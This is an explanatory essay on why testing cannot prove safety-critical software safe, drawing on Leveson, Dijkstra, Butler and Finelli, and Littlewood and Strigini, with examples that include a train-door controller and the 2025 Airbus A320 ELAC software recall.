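# The limits of testing safety-critical software, and Nancy Leveson's case for designing safety into the system

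## What testing is meant to show, and what safety means

A safety-critical system is one whose misbehaviour can kill or injure people, or cause some other loss that its owners, users or regulators find unacceptable. In *Safety Critical Systems*, Knight gives medical devices, aircraft flight controls, weapons and nuclear systems as examples. He adds that many modern information systems are becoming safety-critical too, because their failure can cause financial loss and sometimes death. All of these systems use software, and tens of millions of lines of code is no longer unusual. Engineers mostly find out whether software works by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and checking the results.

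Testing catches many errors, but it has two limits as a way to tell whether a machine will hurt someone. Testers can't try every case, and the document they check the results against may be wrong. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued for decades that errors in that document are the bigger danger, and that engineers have to design safety into the whole system from the start.

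### The vocabulary, with a train door

This section introduces the terms with one example, a computer that opens and closes the doors of a railway carriage. The example is simplified from one that Leveson (2011) uses for her method in *Engineering a Safer World*.

The *inputs* are the signals that reach the controller. Suppose they come from four sources: the driver's door buttons, a speed sensor, a sensor that detects whether the carriage is in line with the platform, and a light beam across the doorway. The outputs are commands to the door motor.

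A program's *state* is everything it holds in memory at one moment. The state and the next input together determine what the program does next. When the driver presses "open", for example, the motor runs if the program has stored that the train is standing at a platform, but nothing happens if it has stored that the train is moving. The program's *state space* is the set of all states it could be in. Each additional yes-or-no fact in memory can double the size of that set, so five such facts allow up to 32 states.

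*Requirements* state what the software must do. For example, a train's door controller might be required to open the doors within two seconds when the driver presses "open" and the train is standing at a platform. To *test* that requirement, someone puts the controller into the right state, presses the button and watches the doors. Testers use the term *test oracle* for whatever determines whether the outcome was right. It can be an engineer with the requirements in hand, an older controller that everyone trusts, or a second program that calculates the expected answer. An oracle is only as reliable as the source of its answers. If something is missing from the requirements, an engineer who judges by them will miss it too.

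*Exhaustive testing* means running the program on every input sequence it could receive and checking every result. Almost no testers can do this, so they need a rule for when to stop, called a *coverage criterion*. A common one is that the tests must run every branch in the code at least once.

*Failure* has a narrower meaning in engineering than in ordinary speech. Leveson defines it as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. A door motor that burns out has failed, and so has a program that leaves the doors shut when it is required to open them. But if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes haven't failed, since nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. If there are no requirements, written or assumed, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable.

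An *accident* is an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. Leveson counts death, injury, property damage, pollution and the loss of a mission as losses. The customer usually decides which losses count, though sometimes a regulator does.

A *hazard* comes one step before the accident. It is a state of the system that will lead to an accident when the surroundings are at their worst. Leveson writes the relation almost as a sum:

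Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident

An open door on a moving train is a hazard of the carriage. A passenger leaning against the door is an environmental condition, and the passenger's fall is the accident. If nobody is leaning there, no loss follows, and engineers call the event an *incident*.

Separating a hazard from the outside conditions that can turn it into an accident helps designers focus on what they can control. The designer of a train's door controller can't control where passengers stand, but can do a good deal to prevent the door from opening at speed. Leveson therefore advises drawing the system's boundary so that the hazards are among the things its designer controls. She also excludes any state that the system has to enter to do its job. Any aeroplane in the air could crash, but calling flight a hazard doesn't help an engineer, because aeroplanes have to fly. It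 is more useful to define the hazard as two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation. By the same reasoning, an open train door is not a hazard in itself, because passengers need to get on and off.

The word "misbehaviour" matters in the definition of a safety-critical system. An earlier definition, in *Building safe software* (Leveson, 1986), depends on whether a *failure* at run time can cause death, injury, loss of property or environmental harm, and Knight's definition also depends on failure. If failure means departing from the requirements, both definitions are too narrow, because they exclude the door controller that fully meets its requirements but still opens the doors onto the track.

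### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether the door controller "works" may want to know any of three things.

1. Correctness: does the code meet its requirements?
2. Reliability: how often will it fail in use?
3. Safety: can the system get into a hazard, and so lead to an accident?

A program is either correct or incorrect, and to be correct it must work properly in every state and for every input. One failed test is enough to show that a program is incorrect, provided the oracle is right, but showing that it is correct is much harder because a passed test covers only the case that somebody tried.

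Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. Suppose the door program has one flaw that keeps the doors shut until the next press if the driver presses "open" and "close" within the same hundredth of a second. The program is incorrect however it is used, but on a line where no driver ever does this it will run for years without failing, while on a line with a sticky button panel it may fail every morning. A reliability figure therefore describes a program together with a pattern of use, and may not hold on a different line. Critical systems can also require extreme reliability. In 1986 Leveson gave one failure in a thousand years as an example, and doubted that anyone could measure whether software reached such a level.

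Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, and the way to achieve it is to eliminate or prevent hazards. The flaw with the two buttons counts against reliability each time it occurs, but it only keeps some passengers waiting behind closed doors at a platform. This is annoying, but hardly a hazard as long as they have another way out in an emergency.

*Engineering a Safer World* uses an automatic door to show that a program can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. Leveson suggests that it is reasonable to require a door in a building to open whenever someone asks, since people must be able to escape a fire. If the same program controls a train door, it will open the door for anyone who presses the button, even when the train is moving at full speed. The code is unchanged, still meets its original requirements, and may never fail. Studying the program alone would not reveal that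 it is safe in the building but lethal on the train.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, holds that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Much of its software came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, whose hardware had kept the same flaws from hurting anyone.

### How software came to control dangerous machines

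People have confused reliability with safety, but according to Leveson this did little harm for a long time.

Before computers, a door controller would have been a circuit of switches and relays. If it had three contacts, one each for speed, platform and driver's button, and each could be open or closed, there would be eight combinations. A technician could test all eight and find any mistake in the wiring diagram. The remaining failures would come from wear, such as a contact welding itself shut or a spring going slack. Leveson writes that when systems were mainly electromechanical, "nearly exhaustive testing was possible", so engineers could remove design errors before use and only random wear-out failures remained. If a machine can hurt people only by breaking, its failure rate is a reasonable measure of its safety.

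In the second chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson adds that designers could understand each of these older systems as a whole. They could plan for the ways parts might interact and guard against harmful interactions. Physical materials helped by limiting how complicated a design could get.

This generalisation comes from experience, without figures, and Leveson's own book has a counterexample from before computers. High-pressure steam engines exploded often and disastrously in the first half of the nineteenth century, because engineers understood little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion affected it, and the safety devices they added did not work. The claim should therefore be limited to machines whose physics engineers understood and whose parts could take up only a few positions. Testing before use could clear out the design errors in those machines.

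Software removed the second of these conditions. A computer is a general-purpose machine that becomes a door controller or an autopilot when someone loads the right instructions. Leveson describes software as the design of a machine without its physical form. Software lets engineers change a design without retooling a factory, make machines smaller and lighter, and build machines that would have been impractical in metal. But extra functions no longer need extra parts, so very little stops the design from growing.

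Computers were used in aircraft, air traffic control and nuclear power for some time before anyone trusted them with direct control. Leveson wrote in 1986 that a "natural reluctance" to add unknown and complex factors to such systems had kept computers out of most safety-critical loops, in which a measurement leads to an action on the machine. That reluctance began to weaken in the late 1970s. By 1986 at least three US Department of Defense standards, one still a draft, called for some safety analysis of software, though Leveson thought it unclear whether any existing procedures could satisfy them. Her survey *Software safety* (1986) treated the subject as a fairly new area of research and dealt mostly with open problems.

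Hardware protections have since become less common. An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action unless some condition holds, such as a bolt that keeps a train door shut when the train is moving faster than walking pace. Leveson reported in 2017 that software often replaces hardware interlocks and backups in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and that it often controls the hardware backups that remain.

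### Nancy Leveson

Leveson received her doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1980 and came to work on safety by chance. In the preface to *Engineering a Safer World*, she recalls that Marion Moon, a system safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft, phoned her in the first week of her first academic job. Other faculty members had passed him along, and she was his last hope. His team was struggling with what he called "software safety" on a torpedo project. She told him that she knew nothing about it but would look into it.

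Leveson's first book, *Safeware* (1995), is a broad account of what safety engineers know and do. By about 2000 she was discouraged, because engineers were carrying out their safety analyses diligently but the analyses did not seem to have much effect on accidents. She concluded that the problem was the underlying assumptions, which dated from a simpler, analogue world. *Engineering a Safer World* replaces them with new ones, built around an accident model called STAMP that traces accidents to inadequate control and not only to broken parts. She doesn't present these ideas as wholly new, and credits the aerospace engineers who founded the discipline of System Safety in the 1950s and the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (Leveson, 2020) still calls for new approaches in both software and system engineering wherever software controls something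 dangerous.

### Too many cases, and the wrong requirements

The relay circuit had eight combinations, and its response depended only on the positions of its contacts at that moment. A computerised door controller's response can depend on everything that has happened since someone switched it on, including the order and timing of events. Testers can try only a sample of these histories, but their results still count as evidence, and one can calculate how much evidence they provide.

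Software can pass a test of every possible history and still be unsafe, because the tests check it against requirements that may themselves be unsafe. For example, the requirements for a train's door controller might say that the doors shall open only when the train has stopped in line with a platform. This rule prevents an obvious hazard, but it also keeps the doors shut if a carriage fills with smoke between two stations and the passengers press the button to open them. Exhaustive tests would include this case, and the oracle would mark it as a pass because the controller followed the requirements.

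Leveson lists both rules for train doors, one about platforms and one about emergency evacuation, and points out that they conflict, so somebody has to resolve the conflict while designing the train. More testing won't resolve it, because the program has no error to find. In 1986 Leveson was already urging that requirements cover what a system shall *not* do as well as what it shall do, and she counted misunderstandings about the desired operation of software among the most important sources of accidents. The smoke example makes it hard to dispute that such accidents can happen. Her claim that nearly all serious accidents involving software are of this sort is much stronger, and it needs support from the record of actual accidents.

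## Why the inputs, paths and states of a program cannot all be tried

Suppose a program receives two whole numbers and returns a third. The computer stores each number in 32 bits, and each bit is a 0 or a 1, so a number can take 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion. Any first number can be paired with any second number, so there are 2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 cases, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A computer that ran and checked a billion cases a second would take about 585 years to get through them all.

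A million computers sharing the work would finish in about five hours. But if the program took a third 32-bit number, the same computers would need 2.5 million years, because every extra bit of input doubles the number of cases.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) did this calculation for a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, the same test would take about seven months. But modern processors multiply 64-bit integers, and testing every pair at that speed would take about 10^22 years.

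The multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of its possible multiplications in its working life. Dijkstra argued that the rest still matter because nobody knows in advance which few it will perform. A programmer who writes "multiply" wants to stop thinking about particular numbers, and can do so only if every product is right.

### Paths, histories and threads

Testers who can't try every input might hope to try every *path*, meaning every route that the computer can take through the code. Glenford Myers's well-known example is a loop that repeats up to 20 times, with five routes through its body. One pass through the loop gives 5 paths, two passes give 5 × 5 = 25, and so on. The total is

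5 + 5^2 + 5^3 + … + 5^20 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14

Testing every path at a thousand tests a second would take about 3,800 years. The true number of paths may be lower, since a fact that decides one branch can also decide a later one, which may make some paths impossible. But even a tester who ran them all would have tried each path with only one set of values, and the code may go wrong on others.

The train's door controller responds according to past inputs as well as current ones, so its testers have to consider sequences of inputs. If each of its four input sources is simplified to a yes or a no, one reading has 2^4 = 16 possible values. At ten readings a second, there are 16^10 possible sequences in one second, about 1.1 × 10^12, and 16^20 in two seconds, about 1.2 × 10^24. Testing a billion sequences a second, a tester would need about 18 minutes to try all the one-second sequences and about 38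 million years to try all the two-second sequences.

Many of these sequences are redundant, because the past affects the controller only through its present state. Five yes-or-no facts allow 32 states, so 32 × 16 = 512 tests cover every state with each of the 16 inputs, provided the tester can put the controller into each state and read off the state that follows. This saving disappears as memory grows. A single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. The program may never reach most of them, but finding out which ones it can reach is also a hard problem.

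Many programs also run several *threads*, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on one processor or run at the same time on several processors. The programmer usually doesn't control the order in which the threads' steps run, and that order can differ between runs with the same inputs. If threads A and B have two steps each, the steps can interleave in six ways: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. For two threads of n steps each, the number is (2n)!/(n!)^2, which is about 1.4 × 10^11 when n = 20.

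Chris Hobbs, a developer at the software company QNX, describes a program of about this size in Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems*. Two threads share a number x, which starts at 0, and each thread adds 1 to it ten times. If an addition takes two steps, reading x and then writing back the new value, each thread has 20 steps. When the threads never collide, x ends at 20. When they collide at every addition, one would expect 10, because each pair of additions counts once. Hobbs ran the program 10,000 times, and x always ended between 10 and 20. Yet it can end at 2:

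1. Thread A reads 0 and pauses before writing.
2. Thread B completes nine additions, so x is 9.
3. A writes 1, which wipes out B's work.
4. B reads 1 for its tenth addition and pauses.
5. A completes its other nine additions, so x is 10.
6. B writes 2, and both threads have finished.

Teachers used this program as a class exercise for many years before a student noticed the problem. Hobbs's runs tried at most one in 14 million of the possible orders, and probably far fewer, since a computer under steady conditions tends to repeat the same few orders. But the program has only a little over 77,000 states, and Hobbs notes that a formal analysis tool can immediately find a 90-step route to the answer 2.

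Dijkstra used this kind of arithmetic to argue that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." He was writing about mechanisms with far too many cases to try, which the tester treats as a black box by looking only at what goes in and what comes out. He concluded that anyone who wants to be convinced that such a mechanism is correct has to look at the structure inside. Taken literally, his remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing them all can prove it correct.

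He thought size made this more pressing. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. For a thousand components that are each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, that is about 37 per cent.

### The gaps between tests

Engineers in other fields don't try every case either. If a steel beam carries one tonne and then two tonnes without bending too far, nobody needs to try one and a half. The bending changes smoothly with the load, so the measurement at two tonnes sets an upper limit on the bending at any smaller load. An engineer can also test the beam well beyond its intended load and rely on the margin.

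Software has no such regularity. Suppose the door controller reads the train's speed in whole kilometres per hour, and its code divides by the difference between that speed and 40. The program works at 39 and 41, but at 40 it divides by zero and may stop. Overloading doesn't help, because a test at 400 km/h would not reveal a fault at 40.

The computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2009) argues in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that software is not continuous, so a successful test on one input is no evidence about a similar one. This is slightly too strong, because programmers write most code to treat whole ranges of values alike, and a pass at 39 does make a pass at 38 more likely. But there is no law, like the one that connects load and bending, that would turn this likelihood into a firm limit.

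Physical structures can also change suddenly. A slender column may carry a growing load and then buckle, but engineers can calculate roughly the load at which it will buckle from a few properties, such as its length and stiffness. A program's behavior can change suddenly at any comparison or division, or wherever a number grows too large for its place in memory, and there may be many thousands of such places.

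### Knowing the right answer

Every test also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the result is correct. An engineer who took a minute to judge each result would need about eight working years for a million tests, and a million is a tiny fraction of 2^64. Testers therefore automate the oracle where they can, but a second program written to check the first may be based on the same misunderstanding and give the same wrong result. For some programs, nobody knows the correct answers in advance, because the program was written to find them.

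An easier option is to check a property that every right answer must have. A multiplier should give the same result for 6 × 7 as for 7 × 6, and a tester can check this for billions of pairs without knowing the products. But a broken multiplier that always returns zero would pass. Such checks find only the mistakes that violate the chosen property, so someone has to think of the right property first.

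Hobbs gives the example of a lift in a three-storey building. A tester might check that no door opens unless the lift is at that door's floor. Hobbs's simple controller could pass this check and still carry a passenger up and down for ever without opening a door. A tester who had never thought of that danger would have no reason to look for it. Even a tester who had thought of it couldn't confirm it by watching the lift, because a door might still open at the next stop.

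### States that no input produces

Memory can also change without the program writing to it, which the counts so far leave out. A high-energy particle, such as a cosmic ray or a neutron, can strike a memory cell and turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Engineers call this a *single event upset*. The program then continues from a state that its inputs might never have produced, so a tester who only feeds it inputs may never see what it does next.

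Such an upset may have led to the recall of thousands of Airbus A320-family aircraft in November 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US investigators' narrative in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds that the event lasted four or five seconds and probably happened during a switch between elevator aileron computers (ELACs). These computers move surfaces on the tail and wings to pitch and roll the aircraft.

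On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its notice to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), limited the vulnerability to one type of flight-control computer (ELAC) running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same type of computer did not have the problem, so airlines had to go back to version L103+ before the next flight, which Airbus estimated would take three hours of labour. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The FAA's version of the order, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), applied to 2,007 American aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change.

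The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious about the cause. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) named a malfunction of the ELAC as a possible contributing factor and warned that, at worst, the tail surfaces could move without a command and overstress the aircraft. Neither that directive nor its replacement, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026), mentions radiation.

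Dewi Daniels, who helped write the aviation software standard DO-178C, is surprised that the trouble appeared so soon after the update. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that aircraft mostly deal with upsets through redundancy. Several channels do the same calculation, and the majority outvotes a corrupted one. Software can add a second defence. For the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of either kind, but he acknowledged that he could only guess, because the US investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

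If the radiation explanation is right, a software update removed a tolerance that the older version had, and tests with ordinary inputs had little chance of revealing the loss. Testers can corrupt memory on purpose, which is called *fault injection*, but they cannot try every case this way either. One kilobyte contains 8,192 bits, and any of them could flip at any moment of any run. These errors are also too frequent to ignore. The Belgian solar research centre SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors an hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025, which came after the JetBlue flight.

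### Choosing the tests well

In *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990) described the testing of critical software as one of the most controversial issues of an age of high technology. Testers can reply to the counting arguments that they don't need to try every case if the cases they choose are good enough, and there are several ways to choose them.

One way to choose tests is to divide the inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups that the program should treat alike, and test a few members of each. If the doors must stay locked above 5 km/h, a tester might try speeds of 0, 5, 6 and 300, plus an impossible reading such as −1. The values at the edges matter because programmers easily write "less than" when they mean "less than or equal to". This method finds many mistakes with little effort. But the classes are based on what the program should do, and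 a mistake can make the program treat one member of a class differently from the rest. The division by zero at 40 km/h is in the class "above 5", but none of the five tests would trigger it. Someone may spot it by reading the code instead of testing.

*Combinatorial testing* looks for faults that appear only when certain settings coincide. Three switches have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings: one with all three switches off, and three with a different two switches on each time. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Such tests can miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once. The four tests for three switches, for example, miss a fault that appears only when all three are on.

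How much this matters depends on how many factors combine to cause real failures. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined failure records from several kinds of software and found that most failures involved one or two factors, and none more than six. This is good evidence that testing small combinations is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that failures involving more factors don't exist, because the records contain only failures that somebody met and reported. A failure that requires eight factors would rarely occur and might well be missing from them. Testers also have to list the factors in advance, and they are unlikely to include the order in which two threads take turns.

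The simplest code coverage criterion requires tests to run every statement at least once, and Jackson writes that even this is very difficult in practice. The preprint of his *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* cites a study of an automatic test generator designed to reach unexecuted branches. The generator was effective at exposing bugs, but on one software component it covered only 43 per cent of the blocks of code and 36 per cent of the branches.

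Aviation standards demand more than this for the most critical software. They require *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means that the tests must show each yes-or-no condition in a decision changing the outcome by itself. Suppose that the train's doors should open under this rule:

pressed AND stopped AND (at platform OR emergency)

Five tests meet the criterion.

| Test | Pressed | Stopped | At platform | Emergency | Doors open |
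|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the button, and the outcome changes, so the button has an effect of its own. Comparing tests 1 and 3 shows the same for "stopped", tests 1 and 4 for "at platform", and tests 4 and 5 for the emergency signal. The four conditions have 2^4 = 16 combinations, but the tester needed only five tests. In general, n conditions need about n + 1 tests instead of 2^n. For 20 conditions, that is 21 tests instead of more than a million.

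Now suppose that the programmer forgets the brackets. Most programming languages group AND before OR, so the computer treats the rule as

(pressed AND stopped AND at platform) OR emergency

All five tests still pass and still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty line. But the doors now open whenever the emergency signal is on, even if the train is moving at full speed and nobody has pressed the button. The program gives the wrong answer in six of the 16 combinations, none of which the five tests cover. Combinatorial testing would have caught this mistake, because any test with the emergency signal on and the train moving exposes it, and this is a good reason to use several methods together.

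Coverage also does not reveal missing code. If the programmer had left out the emergency signal, the decision would have three conditions, and four tests would cover it completely. Jackson called MC/DC extremely costly, and wrote in 2009 that studies had yet to substantiate its benefits.

### When exhaustive testing is feasible

Testers can try everything when the inputs are few, the program stores little or nothing between inputs, timing makes no difference, and they have a trustworthy oracle for every case. A function of a single 32-bit number may meet these conditions, and at a million tests a second, all 4.3 billion values take about 72 minutes. Jackson accepts that some small components can be tested this completely. Hobbs cites a 2003 guidance note for the British railway industry, which suggests that if a device has so few stored states that tests can cover them all, "it may be better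 to regard it as hardware". Such a device is much like the old relay circuit with its eight combinations.

The difficulty returns when engineers connect small parts. Two components with a million states each can form a system with up to 10^12 states, and testing each component separately leaves most of their joint behaviour untried. Engineers who want to test a critical function exhaustively therefore have to design it, before testing starts, to be small and protected from interference by the rest of the software.

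## How much failure-free testing can prove

Most critical programs are too large to test exhaustively, but testers can treat the cases they run as a random sample of those that will arise in use. Pollsters similarly estimate a vote without asking every voter. If the sample matches the real mix of cases, testers can calculate an upper limit on how often the program will fail.

The randomness comes from the inputs. The door controller's two-button flaw, for example, causes a failure every time a driver presses both buttons almost at once. But nobody can predict when a driver will do that, so over months of service the failures come irregularly, at some average rate.

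### The 3/t bound

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and its chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on what happened before. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then

e^(−λt)

A program that fails once in 100 hours on average has a rate of 0.01, so its chance of surviving a 300-hour test is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. Programs with higher rates have an even smaller chance. Someone who sees a program survive 300 hours can therefore rule out rates above 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. In general, setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives λt ≈ 3, so

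95% upper bound on λ ≈ 3/t

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent changes the 3 to 4.6. Confidence of 95 per cent means that a program worse than the bound would have at most a one in twenty chance of passing the test. The probability that a particular program meets the bound also depends on what we had reason to believe about it before the test.

The same rule works if t counts occasions, or miles driven by an autonomous car, instead of hours. If a door controller responds correctly to 3,000 presses of "open" in a row, its chance of failing at the next press is below 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. On a train that opens its doors 300 times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean a failure every three or four days on average.

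| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95%) | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row matters because of the requirement for civil airliners, which allows fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions an hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say this is probably the most quoted requirement. They don't think it is excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

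### Butler and Finelli's testing times

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what such requirements would mean for testing. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, defined *ultra-high reliability* as fewer than one failure in ten million hours, or 10^-7 failures per hour.

Their model starts with single inputs. A flight-control program typically reads its inputs and calculates new outputs ten or more times a second. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

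1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system receives K inputs an hour for t hours, n is Kt and the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt), which is the earlier model with λ = Kp. In Butler and Finelli's example, the probability that a system fails during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10^-9. At ten inputs a second, the system receives 360,000 inputs during the flight, so p can be at most about 2.78 × 10^-15.

A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive to test that engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A failure-free test that established the target with 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long as these average waits.

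### Finding and fixing bugs

When testers find a bug, they fix it and carry on testing, and the program usually improves. A *reliability growth model* extrapolates from this improvement, using the record of failures so far to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix, so testers don't have to test the final version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In program A1, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix, 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, which assumes that each fix divides the failure probability by about four. On that assumption, testers must remove 23 bugs before the probability drops below 2.78 × 10^-15. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, testers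 would need about 340,000 years to find it.

The fitted line shows A1 improving faster than it did with the last two fixes, each of which cut the failure probability by less than half. Slower improvement would mean more bugs to remove, but it wouldn't make the last one any easier to find. That bug must cause failures only slightly more often than the target allows, so finding it takes nearly as long as testing a program that already meets the target. This explanation fits the results for all six programs, where the number of bugs to remove ranged from 9 to 58 but the wait for the last one was always between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

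Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that rarely cause failures remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a bug worse than the old one, and most reliability growth models ignore this possibility.

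### Systems that act rarely

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for programs that receive inputs rarely in service but can be tested quickly on each one, because a short test can then represent many years of use. They calculated the average time to the first failure for the same ten-hour target, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
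| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

This doesn't help with flight control, where nobody can slow the inputs down. Butler and Finelli also expected slower systems to need more computing time for each input, and somebody still has to check every answer.

But some critical systems act rarely. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor may go a year between *demands*, the occasions when it must act. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) describes the software-based primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. The system was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000, because the station had other protections, including a hard-wired backup. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence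 that it met this limit. By the rule above, 99 per cent confidence requires 4,600 demands without a failure.

Computers can now run far more tests than that. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports that a simple test set-up ran 320 cases a second on one processor core, and that the oracle took most of the time. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million cases, which one core could run in four hours. For software that works continuously, showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million hours would take 4.6 million hours of testing, or 525 years.

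### What a tester believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test results. It gives the probability that the program will work for a given time, which is usually what people want to know.

Suppose that the observer knows almost nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, high rates have become less plausible in proportion to e^(−λt). Averaging over all the rates that remain plausible gives a simple result:

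probability of lasting another s hours = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before the program has an even chance of lasting another billion. The same starting assumption also gives a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 3/t, so the two approaches agree in this case.

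Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody is this ignorant, since an engineer may know, for example, that a careful team wrote the program with good methods. They therefore asked what an observer would have to believe in advance to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the program had an even chance of lasting a million. In one example, the observer had to start with a 46 per cent probability that it would last that long, so the test raised that probability by only four percentage points. Nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief, which needs evidence of its own.

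Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought this message was still valid. They objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as 10^-4 or 10^-5 failures per demand. How much anyone can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they noted that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the oracle misses a certain kind of failure, another billion tests with the same oracle won't reduce that chance. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for Sizewell B's.

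### When tests resemble use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of use. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets strict conditions for this. The probability of failure must stay constant, the result of one run must not affect the next, and the testers must detect every failure. The inputs must also occur in exactly the same proportions as they will in service.

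They illustrate the last condition with a program that stops doing its critical job when a certain combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's records contain no such runs, because nobody counted maintenance as normal operation. A new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, and the program fails each time. The low failure rate in the records is useless for predicting how reliable the program will be for this customer, even though the customer's inputs match the records in every other respect.

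Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think such conditions rarely hold. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, until the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/t bound then puts the failure rate below about one in 12,000 hours, but the program fails the next day. Another program counts its runs and fails when the counter overflows, after working 65,535 times.

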